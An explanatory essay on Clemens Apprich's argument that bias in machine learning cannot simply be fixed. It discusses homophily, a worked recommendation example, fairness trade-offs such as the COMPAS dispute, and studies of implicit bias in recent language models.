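# Clemens Apprich on why bias in machine learning cannot simply be fixed

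## What does Clemens Apprich say about bias in machine learning?

Clemens Apprich is a media theorist who writes about how computers filter information and sort people, and about the politics of that sorting. According to the University of Applied Arts Vienna's page *Univ.-Prof. MMag. Dr. Clemens Apprich*, he has been its professor of media theory and history since 2021 and heads its Weibel Institute for Digital Cultures. He studied philosophy, political science and cultural history in Berlin, Bordeaux and Vienna, and later worked at universities in Lüneburg, Montréal and Groningen. He approaches machine learning from the humanities and argues mostly from concepts, history and other people's experiments.

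Apprich's first book in English on these themes, *Technotopia* (2017), is a history of early internet cultures. *Pattern Discrimination* (2018) collects four essays by Apprich, the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, the artist Hito Steyerl and the theorist Florian Cramer. His latest book, *Errant Intelligence* (2026), is a media theory of machine learning. He has been concerned with bias since at least 2018, when he gave an interview titled "The Corrupt State of Artificial Intelligence: Clemens Apprich on Machine Learning and Bias".

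Machine learning means building a system by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Apprich (2018), in *Secret Agents*, a psychoanalytic critique of artificial intelligence, describes it as a reversal of ordinary computing, in which a programmer supplies an algorithm that turns data into a result. In machine learning, the developers supply the inputs and the outputs they want, and the fitting procedure produces an algorithm that turns one into the other. His example is translation. For years programmers tried to write down the vocabulary and grammar of two languages, and the results were so clumsy that they became a standing joke. At the end of 2016 Google moved its translation service to a neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical connections loosely modelled on nerve cells, and the quality improved sharply. Because such a network's rules come from the examples,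 they may also include any other regularity in those examples, whether or not the developers wanted it.

Pattern recognition means using such regularities to classify a new case, for example as a picture of a cat, a spam message, or an applicant who will repay the loan.

### Two senses of "discrimination"

In his introduction to *Pattern Discrimination*, Apprich traces the word "discrimination" to the Latin *discriminare*, to separate or distinguish. In this neutral sense, a person who tells ripe fruit from unripe fruit discriminates. Apprich says the word became openly political in the late nineteenth century, as racist ideology grew, and has since also meant prejudicial treatment of people because of a social category such as race, gender or class.

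Computer scientists kept the older meaning. They use "pattern discrimination" to mean separating a pattern from noise, which Apprich glosses as "the imposition of identity on input data". He chose the word "imposition" carefully because, in his view, a pattern does not already exist in the data for a machine to find. His own chapter, "Data Paranoia", illustrates this with a weather station. The instruments produce strings of digits, which become a temperature only when someone applies a scheme to them, such as the Celsius scale. The public treats the temperature as reliable only within a shared setting, such as the evening forecast. Apprich calls these three layers data, information and knowledge, and he holds that moving from each layer to the next requires interpretation.

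Apprich concludes from this that drawing and applying patterns is political, even when it is described in technical terms. His weather station example doesn't support so broad a conclusion. It shows only that someone chose a scheme and could have chosen a different one. The Celsius scale is also a convention, and it treats nobody unjustly. Whether the choice is political depends on what the scheme sorts and what consequences follow, so his conclusion is much more convincing for credit scores than for thermometers.

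Steyerl gives the book's sharpest statement of the idea, that pattern recognition is a "fundamentally political operation", and Apprich quotes it with approval. She also gives the best example. Analysts studying the customers of a luxury hotel chain found records of a group of 17-year-olds from a wealthy Middle Eastern country who stayed at its hotels all over the world. The analysts assumed the records were errors, because such guests seemed too improbable to exist, and later learned that the records were right. Chun's essay is about homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected, and how network scientists turned it into an axiom. Cramer's is about the interpretation that data analysts cannot avoid and seldom admit to. Apprich draws on all three, but attributing the whole book to him would make him sound more sweeping than he is in the parts he wrote.

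### Three claims

His position on bias comes down to three claims.

1. Pattern recognition always sorts. Anyone who filters information from data has to separate what counts from what does not, and this holds for people as much as for machines.
2. A system that learns from the data of an unequal society repeats that society's inequalities.
3. Better data or better algorithms cannot end racism, which takes political organisation.

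The first claim is close to a definition and hard to dispute. A filter that let everything through would not be a filter.

The second claim is about cause and effect. In *Secret Agents*, Apprich writes that neural networks resemble children in that they learn from the features of the world around them. For a network, that world is a training set put together by engineers. Human language is full of prejudice, so a network that learns from it picks up stereotypes along with grammar. Here he relies on a 2017 article in *Science* by Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who found human-like biases in word meanings that a program had derived from ordinary text. In *Learning How to Learn*, Apprich (2025) points out that if a system learns from past careers that women are less likely than men to succeed at work, its prediction helps to perpetuate the old inequality.

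He is not consistent about how much harm this does. In the labour market example, the system perpetuates an inequality. In *Always Be Filtering*, an essay on filters from cigarette tips to recommendation engines, Apprich (2024) goes further and writes that machines that process biased data "exacerbate existing inequalities". If a bank replaced its loan officers with a model of their past decisions, the gap between groups might stay unchanged or might widen, and we could find out which only by measuring it. The second claim requires only the milder version, that the system perpetuates inequality.

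Apprich made the third claim most bluntly in an interview, *In Conversation with Clemens Apprich on ‘Decolonizing Technology’*. When the curator Elisabeth Falkensteiner asked whether there was a way out, he replied, "You simply cannot fight racism by using better data or algorithms." He added that the fight is political and that online media can play only a supporting part in it. The university's record of the interview, Falkensteiner's *Decolonizing Technology* (2022), dates it to 1 October 2022.

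This claim is about racism, a much larger problem than the error rate of a piece of software. Engineers who practise debiasing (changing data, training or outputs to reduce a measured difference between groups) could agree with it entirely and continue their work. Apprich does not reject technical measures as such. In "Data Paranoia" he welcomed the tools that Twitter and Instagram had introduced against racist and sexist abuse as "a first remedy", but insisted that the long-term task was to reorganise the social and technical world around them.

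None of the three claims follows from another. A machine that sorts coins discriminates in the neutral sense but harms no one, so the step from sorting to inequality needs a further premise about where the examples come from. To conclude that repairing the software will not end racism, one also needs the premise that racism is rooted in institutions and conduct outside the software. A critic may therefore accept the first claim, accept the second only for some systems, and still think the third too pessimistic or too obvious.

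### His wording from 2018 to 2026

Apprich's statements differ on whether bias is inherent in machine learning.

On the last page of "Data Paranoia", Apprich describes pattern discrimination, the ability to filter information from data, as "an essential part of human, but also nonhuman, cognition". In the next sentence he writes that what is at stake is "how and to what extent" the patterns rest on racist, sexist and classist beliefs. This implies that the extent can vary, so he is not claiming that machines are prejudiced by nature.

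*Secret Agents*, from the same year, is less clear because Apprich also uses "bias" in its statistical sense. Statisticians divide the error a learned system makes on new cases into bias, a tendency to get the same thing wrong every time, and variance, a tendency to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Apprich introduces this distinction and within a few sentences moves on to stereotypes in language and to networks that discriminate by race, class and gender, without noting that the meaning of "bias" has changed. Yet a network that reproduced the associations in a prejudiced body of text without any error would have no statistical bias and a great deal of social bias.

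Apprich brings in another meaning of bias when he adds that the learning process implies "knowledge and assumptions beyond the data". Computer scientists call such assumptions inductive bias. A learning method needs them to go beyond the examples it has seen, because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and expects 8, for instance, has assumed that the simplest rule is the right one. Without such assumptions, a system could memorise its examples but would have no basis for predicting new cases. This kind of bias is inherent in machine learning and has no necessary connection with prejudice.

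In the 2022 interview, Apprich told Falkensteiner that data bias and algorithmic discrimination are not "inherent to the technology" but have to do with the logics that people make these technologies implement. He traced those logics to a backward-looking identity politics, and said that the ideas fed to the technologies are male and white, not the technologies themselves. These logics include more than data. His main example is the assumption that closeness between data points is significant in itself, which he connects, following Chun, with the history of segregated housing in the United States. Designers bring that assumption to a recommendation system before it processes any data.

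Apprich's denial is in tension with his praise for the scholar Ramon Amaro in the same conversation. He describes Amaro as one of the few people to have truly taken up the challenge of making new technological visions. According to Apprich, Amaro holds that modern statistics, the basis of machine learning, has a mostly racist history and logic, so improving its procedures is not enough. If the logic of statistics is racist, the problem lies much closer to the technology than Apprich had just said. He does not reconcile the two positions. The simplest explanation is that he admires Amaro's ambition without accepting the whole diagnosis, though he does not say so.

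By 2024 his emphasis had shifted from where bias comes from to what one can do with it. In *Always Be Filtering* he calls machine bias "not solely a technical problem", since automated tools reintroduce inequity when people place them in a world that already discriminates. He then draws the unexpectedly hopeful conclusion that social bias can be studied once it has entered an algorithm, and that machine code may reveal what political institutions, bureaucracies and informal networks used to hide. He has a point, since an official's prejudice may leave no trace in any single file, whereas a researcher can run a model on ten thousand invented applicants who differ only in their names. But Apprich writes that the bias is "hardcoded", which is misleading for learned systems, because their bias is spread over the fitted numbers and isn't contained in any line of code. A researcher has to find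 it by testing the system's behaviour, which requires access that companies often refuse. Apprich's call in the same essay for more transparent and accountable filters suggests that he sees this difficulty.

That essay also contains the passages most favourable to the view that bias is inescapable. Apprich speaks of "human – that is biased – data", as if the two adjectives meant the same. He argues that filter algorithms reproduce racist, sexist and classist beliefs because they are subject to the same order of language as people are. In the conclusion he writes that any filter has to discriminate in one way or another, so the question is "not how to prevent bias and discrimination". Taken alone, this is close to resignation, but he asks instead why we filter in this way and not in another, which implies that he believes other ways exist. In the preceding paragraph, he says that the trouble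 with recommendation systems is less the filtering than how closely the underlying patterns match a retrograde politics of identity.

*Learning How to Learn* contains the most concise version of the ambiguity between inductive and social bias. Apprich argues that all learning depends on assigning particular cases to general categories, and that the learner needs some prior idea of what the categories are. This inference is "biased, of course", he says, but necessary. In context he means inductive bias. But he also thinks these prior ideas are largely social, since models constantly draw on social categories and norms. He says only that the features a model picks up "often" correlate with gendered and racialised categories, which does not imply that every learned system must be socially biased. The fact that learning requires some categories does not settle whether it requires gendered and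 racialised ones.

*Errant Intelligence* adds little on this point. The publisher's description lists "inherent biases", along with hidden labour and "assumed logics", among the things the book exposes in artificial intelligence. Apprich published the same description in the university's record of the book, so he presumably accepts it. But it doesn't indicate whether the biases are prejudices about people or the assumptions that any learning method needs. The book's main concern suggests the latter. At the start of the *Conclusion*, Apprich argues that neural networks and language models remain tied to formal logic, because they run on logic gates and Boolean algebra, and that theorists should stop picturing them as brains. That passage does not mention race, gender or class. The phrase in the description is weak evidence that he has withdrawn what he told Falkensteiner.

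### Strong and weak readings

Apprich's texts support the reading that sorting is unavoidable in any learned system and that society supplies the content, rather than the stronger reading that social bias itself is unavoidable. He states the weaker claim directly in 2022. It also makes sense of the qualification he added in 2018 and explains why he asks about alternatives in 2024. The passages that suggest the stronger claim mostly rely on a shift in the meaning of "bias".

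The third claim supports the same conclusion. Apprich's appeal to politics presupposes that machines would learn something different from different social relations. If every learned system had to be racist whatever the society around it was like, political organisation would be no more use against the racism of machines than better data, and a society that had overcome its inequalities would still find its software restoring them. The strong reading also fails for systems such as a network that sorts images of galaxies, and Apprich leaves room for these when he writes that "most" of today's machines process human data.

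The two readings lead to much the same near-term expectations for systems that deal with people. As long as a society is unequal, its records will show it, and anyone who fits a model to those records should expect to find the inequality in the results. The readings differ over what could change this. In Apprich's view, cleaning the records would not be enough, because society also shapes the system through the people who decide what it should treat as similar.

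## How does recognising patterns lead to discrimination?

Sorting turns into discrimination against people through a series of decisions about which records to trust, which categories to use, what makes two people similar, and what to predict about one person from the behaviour of others. Apprich and his co-authors write about all of these decisions, mostly in separate texts.

### Deciding what counts as signal

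Steyerl took her story about the teenage hotel guests from a magazine article on data cleaning. Kopytoff explains in *Big data's dirty problem* (2014) that analysts usually let software search a large dataset for unusual values and then review what it flags. These values include both mistakes and unexpected facts.

In Steyerl's retelling, the analysts dismissed the records as dirty data, and she concludes that rich "brown teenagers" were too improbable for the system to keep. In Kopytoff's version, the team had a suspicion and checked it, and he doesn't mention anyone deleting anything. His article also suggests a prejudice about age. The hotel's computers logged every guest under 22 as "low-income", whatever their nationality, and the executives had never considered that teenagers might have money. Race may have added to the analysts' disbelief, but the article gives no evidence of that.

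Steyerl's general point doesn't depend on these details. If the team had deleted the records, a model fitted to the rest would have contained no rich teenagers, and the same cleaning rule would have removed next year's teenagers too. She argues that the patterns analysts find in large datasets are partly the ones they already assumed were there. She compares this to ancient Greece, where, according to the philosopher Jacques Rancière, the sounds made by affluent local men counted as speech and those made by women, slaves and foreigners counted as noise. The comparison is a stretch, because the Greeks meant to exclude these people, while the hotel was losing business by mistake and had good reason to correct it.

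An analyst can't keep every record either, because some improbable ones really are false. Steyerl herself cites a survey of more than 2,400 British consumers, 60% of whom said they had deliberately given false information online. Whether the filtering is fair depends on whether someone checks the improbable records, and does so with equal patience for every group.

### Drawing categories

The hotel's rule about guests under 22 used a category that someone had set up before any analysis began. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020), a survey of what researchers mean by "bias", calls this kind of choice specification bias. For example, the designers of a loan system choose which facts about an applicant to use and what to predict. They may have to invent a concept such as "creditworthiness" and decide where "low" ends and "medium" begins.

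A learned system also forms categories from its examples, and Apprich uses Google's DeepDream to show what those categories can contain. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) describe how they turned a network trained to classify images into one that generates them. They fed it an image, picked one of its layers, altered the image to strengthen whatever that layer had detected, and then repeated the process. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike with each pass, until a detailed bird appeared. The network had learned mostly from pictures of animals, so it filled the sky with animals.

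In "Data Paranoia", Apprich says that DeepDream's network overidentifies with its training set, becomes paranoid, and so reveals how it works inside. He also describes DeepDream as paranoid in *The Paranoid Machine*. He uses the term for an overproduction of meaning, not an illness. He says a paranoid person holds the same beliefs as everyone else but affirms them too strongly, which exposes beliefs that normally stay hidden.

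This is misleading as a description of the technique. The dogs in the clouds come from the loop that the engineers added, and a network that only classifies photographs doesn't produce them. Overidentifying also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples, including their accidental details, and then does badly on new ones. A network could classify new photographs very well and still produce dogs when run in this loop.

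But Apprich is right that the pictures show what the network's categories contain, and another example from the same engineers supports him better than the animals do. When they generated images of dumbbells, muscular arms were attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggest that every dumbbell in the training pictures may have had an arm holding it. In the same way, the sex of most managers could become part of a network's category "manager". The engineers presented their method as a way to find and correct such errors, which implies that different photographs would have produced a different category. Apprich also follows Steyerl in concluding that the images represent "our current techno-capitalist system", but the choice of training pictures explains the animals well enough without that conclusion.

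### Where homophily came from

To predict what a particular person will do, a recommendation system also needs a measure of how alike people are. Apprich links this measure to segregated housing through a study from the 1940s.

In 1947 researchers from Columbia University began a survey at Addison Terrace, a public housing project in Pittsburgh that they code-named Hilltown. About half the residents were Black and half white, and with one exception they lived in separate buildings. In a 1954 essay, the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton used the answers to three of the survey's more than a hundred questions: who the residents' closest friends were, whether Black and white people should live together in housing projects, and whether they got along in this one. The essay introduced the words "homophily", for the tendency of similar people to become friends, and "heterophily", for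 the opposite tendency.

*Homophily* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2019), a history of the concept that Apprich cites, gives the figures. Among the white residents, 34% were "liberals", who favoured mixed housing and thought it was working. Another 21% were "illiberals", who opposed it and thought it was failing, and 45% were "ambivalents", who opposed it but admitted that people got along. Liberals made up 45% of other liberals' friends, compared with 34% of the white residents. Illiberals made up 24% of other illiberals' friends, only slightly more than their 21% share of the white residents. Most friendships in the study were between members of different groups, so the founding example of homophily contained more heterophily than homophily.

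The evidence was weak in other ways too. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) went back to Merton's archive for *Living In/difference, or How to Imagine Ambi-valent Networks*, and report that the illiberals' preference for each other was not statistically significant, as Lazarsfeld and Merton admitted. The two sociologists had also left out the Black residents, 88% of whom were liberal, because too few held other views to allow a comparison. Most Black residents agreed with the white liberals about housing, yet close friendships stayed almost entirely within each race. Shared opinions were evidently not enough to make people friends when they lived in separate buildings in a segregated city.

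Merton himself did not think of homophily as a law. A footnote in the 1954 essay calls homophily and heterophily "descriptive, not interpretative, concepts". An unpublished 1949 manuscript, which he wrote with Marie Jahoda and Patricia Salter West, says that homophily is "not a fixed tendency" and attributes it to social and cultural forces. The general model came from Lazarsfeld, who wrote the second half of the essay. The researchers had interviewed people only once, so he had to imagine how friendships began and ended. He supposed that people with the same values find each other's company rewarding and that friendships between people with different values are unstable.

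### Do network models produce segregation?

Chun's essay "Queerying Homophily" traces the idea in network science, the study of systems as points and the connections between them. In 2001, Miller McPherson, Lynn Smith-Lovin and James Cook opened an influential review with the principle that "similarity breeds connection". They called race and ethnicity the biggest divide in American social networks. Their list of causes included geography, family ties and work roles, but Chun points out that it left out racism. By then, sociologists had gone from trying to explain homophily to using it as an explanation.

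Chun makes two arguments from this, which need different evidence. The first is that models that assume homophily are circular. Damon Centola and colleagues, for example, simulated people who could drop a neighbour who shared none of their cultural traits, and the population divided into cultural niches. Chun says that starting from homophily "cooks the ending point it discovers".

In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, simulated households move if too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. The model is interesting because large segregated areas form even though no household wants them. This result follows from Schelling's assumptions, but that is true of every model and is not in itself a defect. Chun's better objection is to what Schelling left out. He deliberately excluded organised action and economic segregation, which meant leaving out the government-backed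 programmes that kept Black Americans from buying homes in many neighbourhoods. His model shows that mild preferences would be enough to segregate a city, but it is not evidence that they segregated Pittsburgh.

Her other argument is that networks "create and spawn the reality they imagine" once people use them. She cites the "heat list" of the Chicago police, who used social ties, among other things, to predict who would kill or be killed. An evaluation found that the list did not reduce homicides, but that people on it were 2.88 times as likely as comparable people to be arrested for a shooting. This is good evidence that a prediction about a person can change what happens to them, though it is about arrests, not segregation.

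Her evidence on segregation is more mixed. She cites a study of 1,640 students on Facebook by Andreas Wimmer and Kevin Lewis, who traced much of the apparent racial homophily to other causes, such as shared regional background and one aspect of the platform's design, its requirement that friendship be mutual. Kurgan and colleagues use a simple model of a growing network to illustrate how segregation depends on the rules that designers choose. An integrated network stayed integrated when the rules made links across different values likely, and became segregated when they made such links unlikely. Suggesting friends of friends, as Facebook does, reinforced whichever structure was already there.

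### Predicting from neighbours

Apprich applies Chun's argument to collaborative filtering, which recommends to a person what people with similar past behaviour chose. In the later part of "Always Be Filtering", he explains that the system keeps a large table of the items each user clicked, watched or bought. It finds the users most like the target user and weights their interests accordingly. He points out that "personalisation" is therefore misleading, because the system lumps people together and predicts each one's behaviour from the histories of others.

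Real tables are huge and mostly empty, since nobody has clicked on more than a tiny part of what is on offer. Engineers compress them into embeddings, short lists of numbers that summarise each user and item. Apprich worries that these numbers may capture class, gender or race. A retailer can't easily ask customers about these, but it can estimate them from a combination of other variables, such as postcode and buying behaviour, which computer scientists call proxies. He says this hides old power relations behind the "natural preferences" of individual users.

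Apprich then claims that the patterns collaborative filtering uncovers are "precisely those patterns" that have produced racism, sexism and classism for centuries. That goes too far, because the compression keeps whatever best accounts for the clicks, which could be class but could equally be a taste for horror films.

An example with two neighbourhoods of four users each shows when he is right. Each user clicks on their own neighbourhood's local news and on one of two job adverts, J1 or J2. In the first neighbourhood, three users click J1 and one clicks J2. In the second, one clicks J1 and three click J2. The system has no information about anyone's race, income or address.

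Suppose a new user has clicked only on the first neighbourhood's news. The system compares her with the others by cosine similarity, which for simple clicks is the number of items two users share, divided by the square root of the product of their total clicks. She has one click and everyone else has two. She shares one item with each user from the first neighbourhood, so her similarity to each of them is 1/√2, or about 0.71. She shares nothing with users from the second, so her similarity to them is zero. An advert's score is the sum of her similarities to the people who clicked it, so J1 gets 2.12 and J2 gets 0.71. For a new reader of the second neighbourhood's news, the scores are reversed.

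If the system shows only the top advert, every such newcomer to the first neighbourhood sees J1 and none sees J2. A 75/25 split has become 100/0 without anyone using a group label. If J1 offers warehouse work, J2 offers management jobs, and the neighbourhoods differ by race because of past housing policy, the system is discriminating in the ordinary, unjust sense. If J1 and J2 are similar jobs in similar cafés, it has sorted people without doing them much harm.

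The example also reproduces Chun's loop. If four newcomers join the first neighbourhood and click the only advert they see, J1 then has seven clicks there and J2 has one. The recorded preference for J1 rises from 75% to 87.5%, though nobody's tastes have changed.

### Testing the argument

The example has several parts that one can change separately. The table gives the scores for a newcomer to the first neighbourhood.

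| What the system does | Score for J1 | Score for J2 | Top advert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clicks, similar users count most | 2.12 | 0.71 | J1 |
| Each neighbourhood splits two and two | 1.41 | 1.41 | Tie |
| Original clicks, similarity ignored | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Original clicks, dissimilar users count most | 1.88 | 3.29 | J2 |

When each neighbourhood splits two and two, the same method produces no difference. The method relies on an inductive bias, the assumption that people who clicked the same things before will do so again. Any learning method needs some such assumption, a point Hellström and colleagues credit to a 1980 paper by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. But the assumption produced unequal treatment only when the clicks already differed between the groups and the system used something that distinguished the groups, here the local news. Hellström and colleagues similarly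 conclude, more generally, that bias in the steps that lead to a model may or may not influence the social bias of the result.

The designers' assumptions still contribute to the discrimination. A system that ignored similarity and counted all the clicks together would find four for each advert and treat both neighbourhoods alike. The data are the same as in the original case and only the inductive bias has changed, so Apprich has good reason to look beyond the data to the idea that closeness is meaningful. There is also a commercial reason that idea persists. If newcomers share the tastes of the people already there, guessing from neighbours is right three times out of four, while guessing from the total is right only half the time.

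Chun asks what would happen if clusters represented difference instead of similarity. One crude way to do this is to weight each user by one minus the similarity. Newcomers to the first neighbourhood then see only J2, and newcomers to the second see only J1. The separation is as complete as before, but each group now sees the other's advert. Chun presumably wants people to see a mixture, which here depends on the rule for showing adverts. If the system showed each advert in proportion to its original score, J1 would appear three times out of four in the first neighbourhood, and the split would stay at 75/25 instead of widening.

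The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli (2019), in *How a Machine Learns and Fails*, distinguishes three types of bias by their cause. World bias is the inequality that exists in society before anyone builds a system. Data bias enters when people capture, format and label the data. One of his examples is a famous set of 60,000 handwritten numbers, which came only from American high school students and employees of the Census Bureau. Algorithmic bias arises when computational errors, compression and approximation further amplify the other two.

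Pasquinelli's scheme is clearer than Apprich's single word "bias", and most of the example fits it. If the two neighbourhoods click differently because employers have long treated them differently, that is world bias, whereas recording clicks from only one of them would be data bias. The jump from 75/25 to 100/0 is amplification, but Pasquinelli's explanation of amplification doesn't cover it, because the system compressed nothing and made no computational error. It calculated the scores correctly, and the jump came from someone's decision to show only the top-scoring option. An engineer who followed Pasquinelli's account would look for the fault in the model instead of in that decision.

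### How far homophily reaches

Apprich says that homophily underlies "most" filter algorithms and recommendation systems, but he does not extend this claim to all machine learning. The limit is easy to miss because he also mentions k-nearest-neighbour, a general method that classifies a new case according to the most similar known cases. This method assumes that similar things belong in the same category, whereas homophily is a narrower assumption about connections between people. A program that reads handwritten numbers needs only the first assumption, since two sevens usually look alike.

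Even learning from networks does not require homophily. In a dating network of heterosexual couples, every link joins a man and a woman. A program that guessed a person's sex by copying their partner's would always be wrong, but a program could learn from examples that partners differ and guess correctly every time. Computer scientists call such networks heterophilous and have designed learning methods for them. Chun jokes that the axiom of homophily turns heterosexuality into an anomaly, and this is literally true for a program that can only copy neighbours. But the better program would not prevent discrimination. It could work out the sex of someone who had never disclosed it, and an employer could use the answer to discriminate just as easily as one from a system built on homophily.

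## How much can technical debiasing achieve?

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning define and measure unequal treatment by learned systems and try to reduce it. Their best reply to Apprich's third claim is that anyone can check whether a repair has worked. A bank can count how many reliable borrowers its model rejects in each group, change the model and count again. It can also compare the model with the loan officers it replaces, and the model sometimes does better. In 2002 Gates, Perry and Zorn reported that automated mortgage underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. If a model discriminates less than the people it replaces, using it does some good even though racism persists.

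Engineers can intervene at three points. They can change the data, for instance by collecting more examples from an underrepresented group. They can change the training, by adding a penalty when the model's results differ between groups. Or they can change the outputs, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

### Why the measures conflict

Each of these repairs needs a target, and the obvious targets conflict. Suppose a bank uses a test to predict which loan applicants will default, and there are two groups of 100 applicants. In each group, the test flags 80% of the people who will default, and 80% of the people it flags do default.

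| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will default | 50 | 20 |
| Will repay | 50 | 80 |
| Defaulters flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Reliable people flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who default | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Share of reliable people flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The bank can say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, but a reliable applicant from the first group can object that she is four times as likely as a reliable applicant from the second to lose her loan by mistake.

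Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic. Call the share of a group that defaults p, its base rate. PPV is the share of flagged people who default, FNR the share of defaulters the test misses, and FPR the share of reliable people it flags. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups, and only p/(1 − p) differs. It is 1 for the first group and 0.25 for the second, so the rates of wrongful flags are 20% and 5%.

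The bank has to give something up to equalise the rates of wrongful flags. It could wrongly flag 16 of the 80 reliable people in the second group, but then only half of the people flagged in that group would default, and nobody in the first group would gain. Or it could cut the rate in the first group to 5% and keep its flags equally dependable, but then it would catch only a fifth of that group's defaulters. Choosing between these options is a value judgement about who should be harmed by the bank's mistakes.

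Chouldechova was writing about a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. With base rates that far apart, both sides could be right. The equation takes these rates as given, but they are open to question because records of reoffending depend partly on whom the police arrest.

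Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They required a score to mean the same thing in each group, and people with the same eventual outcome to get the same average score regardless of group. A method can meet all these conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer's judgments as well as a neural network's predictions.

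The exception for equal base rates matters most for Apprich. If one group defaults more often because employers pay its members less, better wages could bring the base rates together in a way that no change to the bank's software could. Here his third claim is strictly correct. But the conflict is no reason to prefer human judgement, and it also arises between groups whose rates differ for innocent reasons.

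It is also less severe in practice than the proofs suggest. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) points out that practitioners seldom need exact equality, and that many models become possible once they tolerate small gaps. If the bank raises the cut-off for the first group so that eight fewer people are flagged, four of whom will default, it catches 72% of that group's defaulters and wrongly flags 12% of its reliable members, and 86% of the people it flags do default. The second group's figures remain 80%, 5% and 80%. Every gap is now below ten percentage points, which Bell and colleagues think may be acceptable in some settings.

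The compromise leaves the bank with four more bad loans. Two people with the same score can also get different answers because of their group, and a reliable applicant from the first group is still more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused. Deciding whether that is fair enough is another value judgement, though an easier one than the original choice.

### A repair that worked and a repair that failed

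The best-known success concerns an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm was given no information about race, but it was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to have it predict a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%.

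This is a problem for anyone who reads Apprich as saying that technical repair is futile. The better algorithm was much fairer, even though the hospitals were as unequal as before. But the case also supports his advice to look beyond the data. The fault lay in the decision to treat cost as a measure of need, and more records of the same kind would not have corrected it. The repair stopped low spending from counting as good health, but it did not remove the inequality in spending.

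The best-known failure concerns word embeddings, which give similar numbers to words that people use in similar contexts. Earlier researchers had subtracted the numbers for "she" from those for "he" to obtain a "gender direction". They then removed that direction from supposedly neutral words, such as "nurse", so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the stereotypes had gone. They took the 500 words that leaned most male before the repair and the 500 that leaned most female, and had a program sort them into two clusters by similarity. The clusters matched the old gender lean for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair and about 50% for guessing. The figure was 85.6% for another method, which tried to confine gender to a single number that users could then drop. The repair had separated "nurse"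 from "she" but left it close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

Apprich's worry about proxies applies here, because a program that sorts CVs could still learn to favour men through words that mostly men use, even if nothing in the program referred to sex. But Gonen and Goldberg tested only two methods, both based on the same narrow definition of gender bias. Their results show that engineers can meet a definition of bias and still miss most of the problem, but not that every repair must fail this way.

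### Bias in recent language models

Something similar happens with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train them to avoid prejudiced answers, and they do well on tests that ask about prejudice directly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 such tests. When a question didn't include enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly pointed this out 98% of the time instead of falling back on a stereotype.

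Bai and colleagues then adapted an indirect test from psychology. They gave a model a list of words such as "marvelous" and "awful" and asked it to write "black" or "white" next to each. In one run, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight positive words and "black" next to all eight negative ones. Across eight models and more than 33,000 prompts, they found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

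Colour words are a doubtful measure of racism, because "black" has had gloomy meanings that have nothing to do with people. The researchers' other test is better evidence. They asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people, such as which of Ben and Julia should lead a workshop on management and which should lead one on weddings. Most models tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. The bias in these decisions was weaker than in the word lists but again appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that training meant to make models behave well can increase implicit bias, which they attribute to a reduced awareness of race.

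More recent results are less uniform. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on newer models, with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. On their scale, 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype and 0 means no bias either way. With reasoning, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's score fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but this compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Apsel and Jones found no similar reduction for associations unrelated to social groups, so reasoning doesn't weaken every association a model has learned.

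Decisions about jobs matter more than word tests. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen models pairs of applications identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6 points economists had measured among large American employers. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. The 2023 model also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

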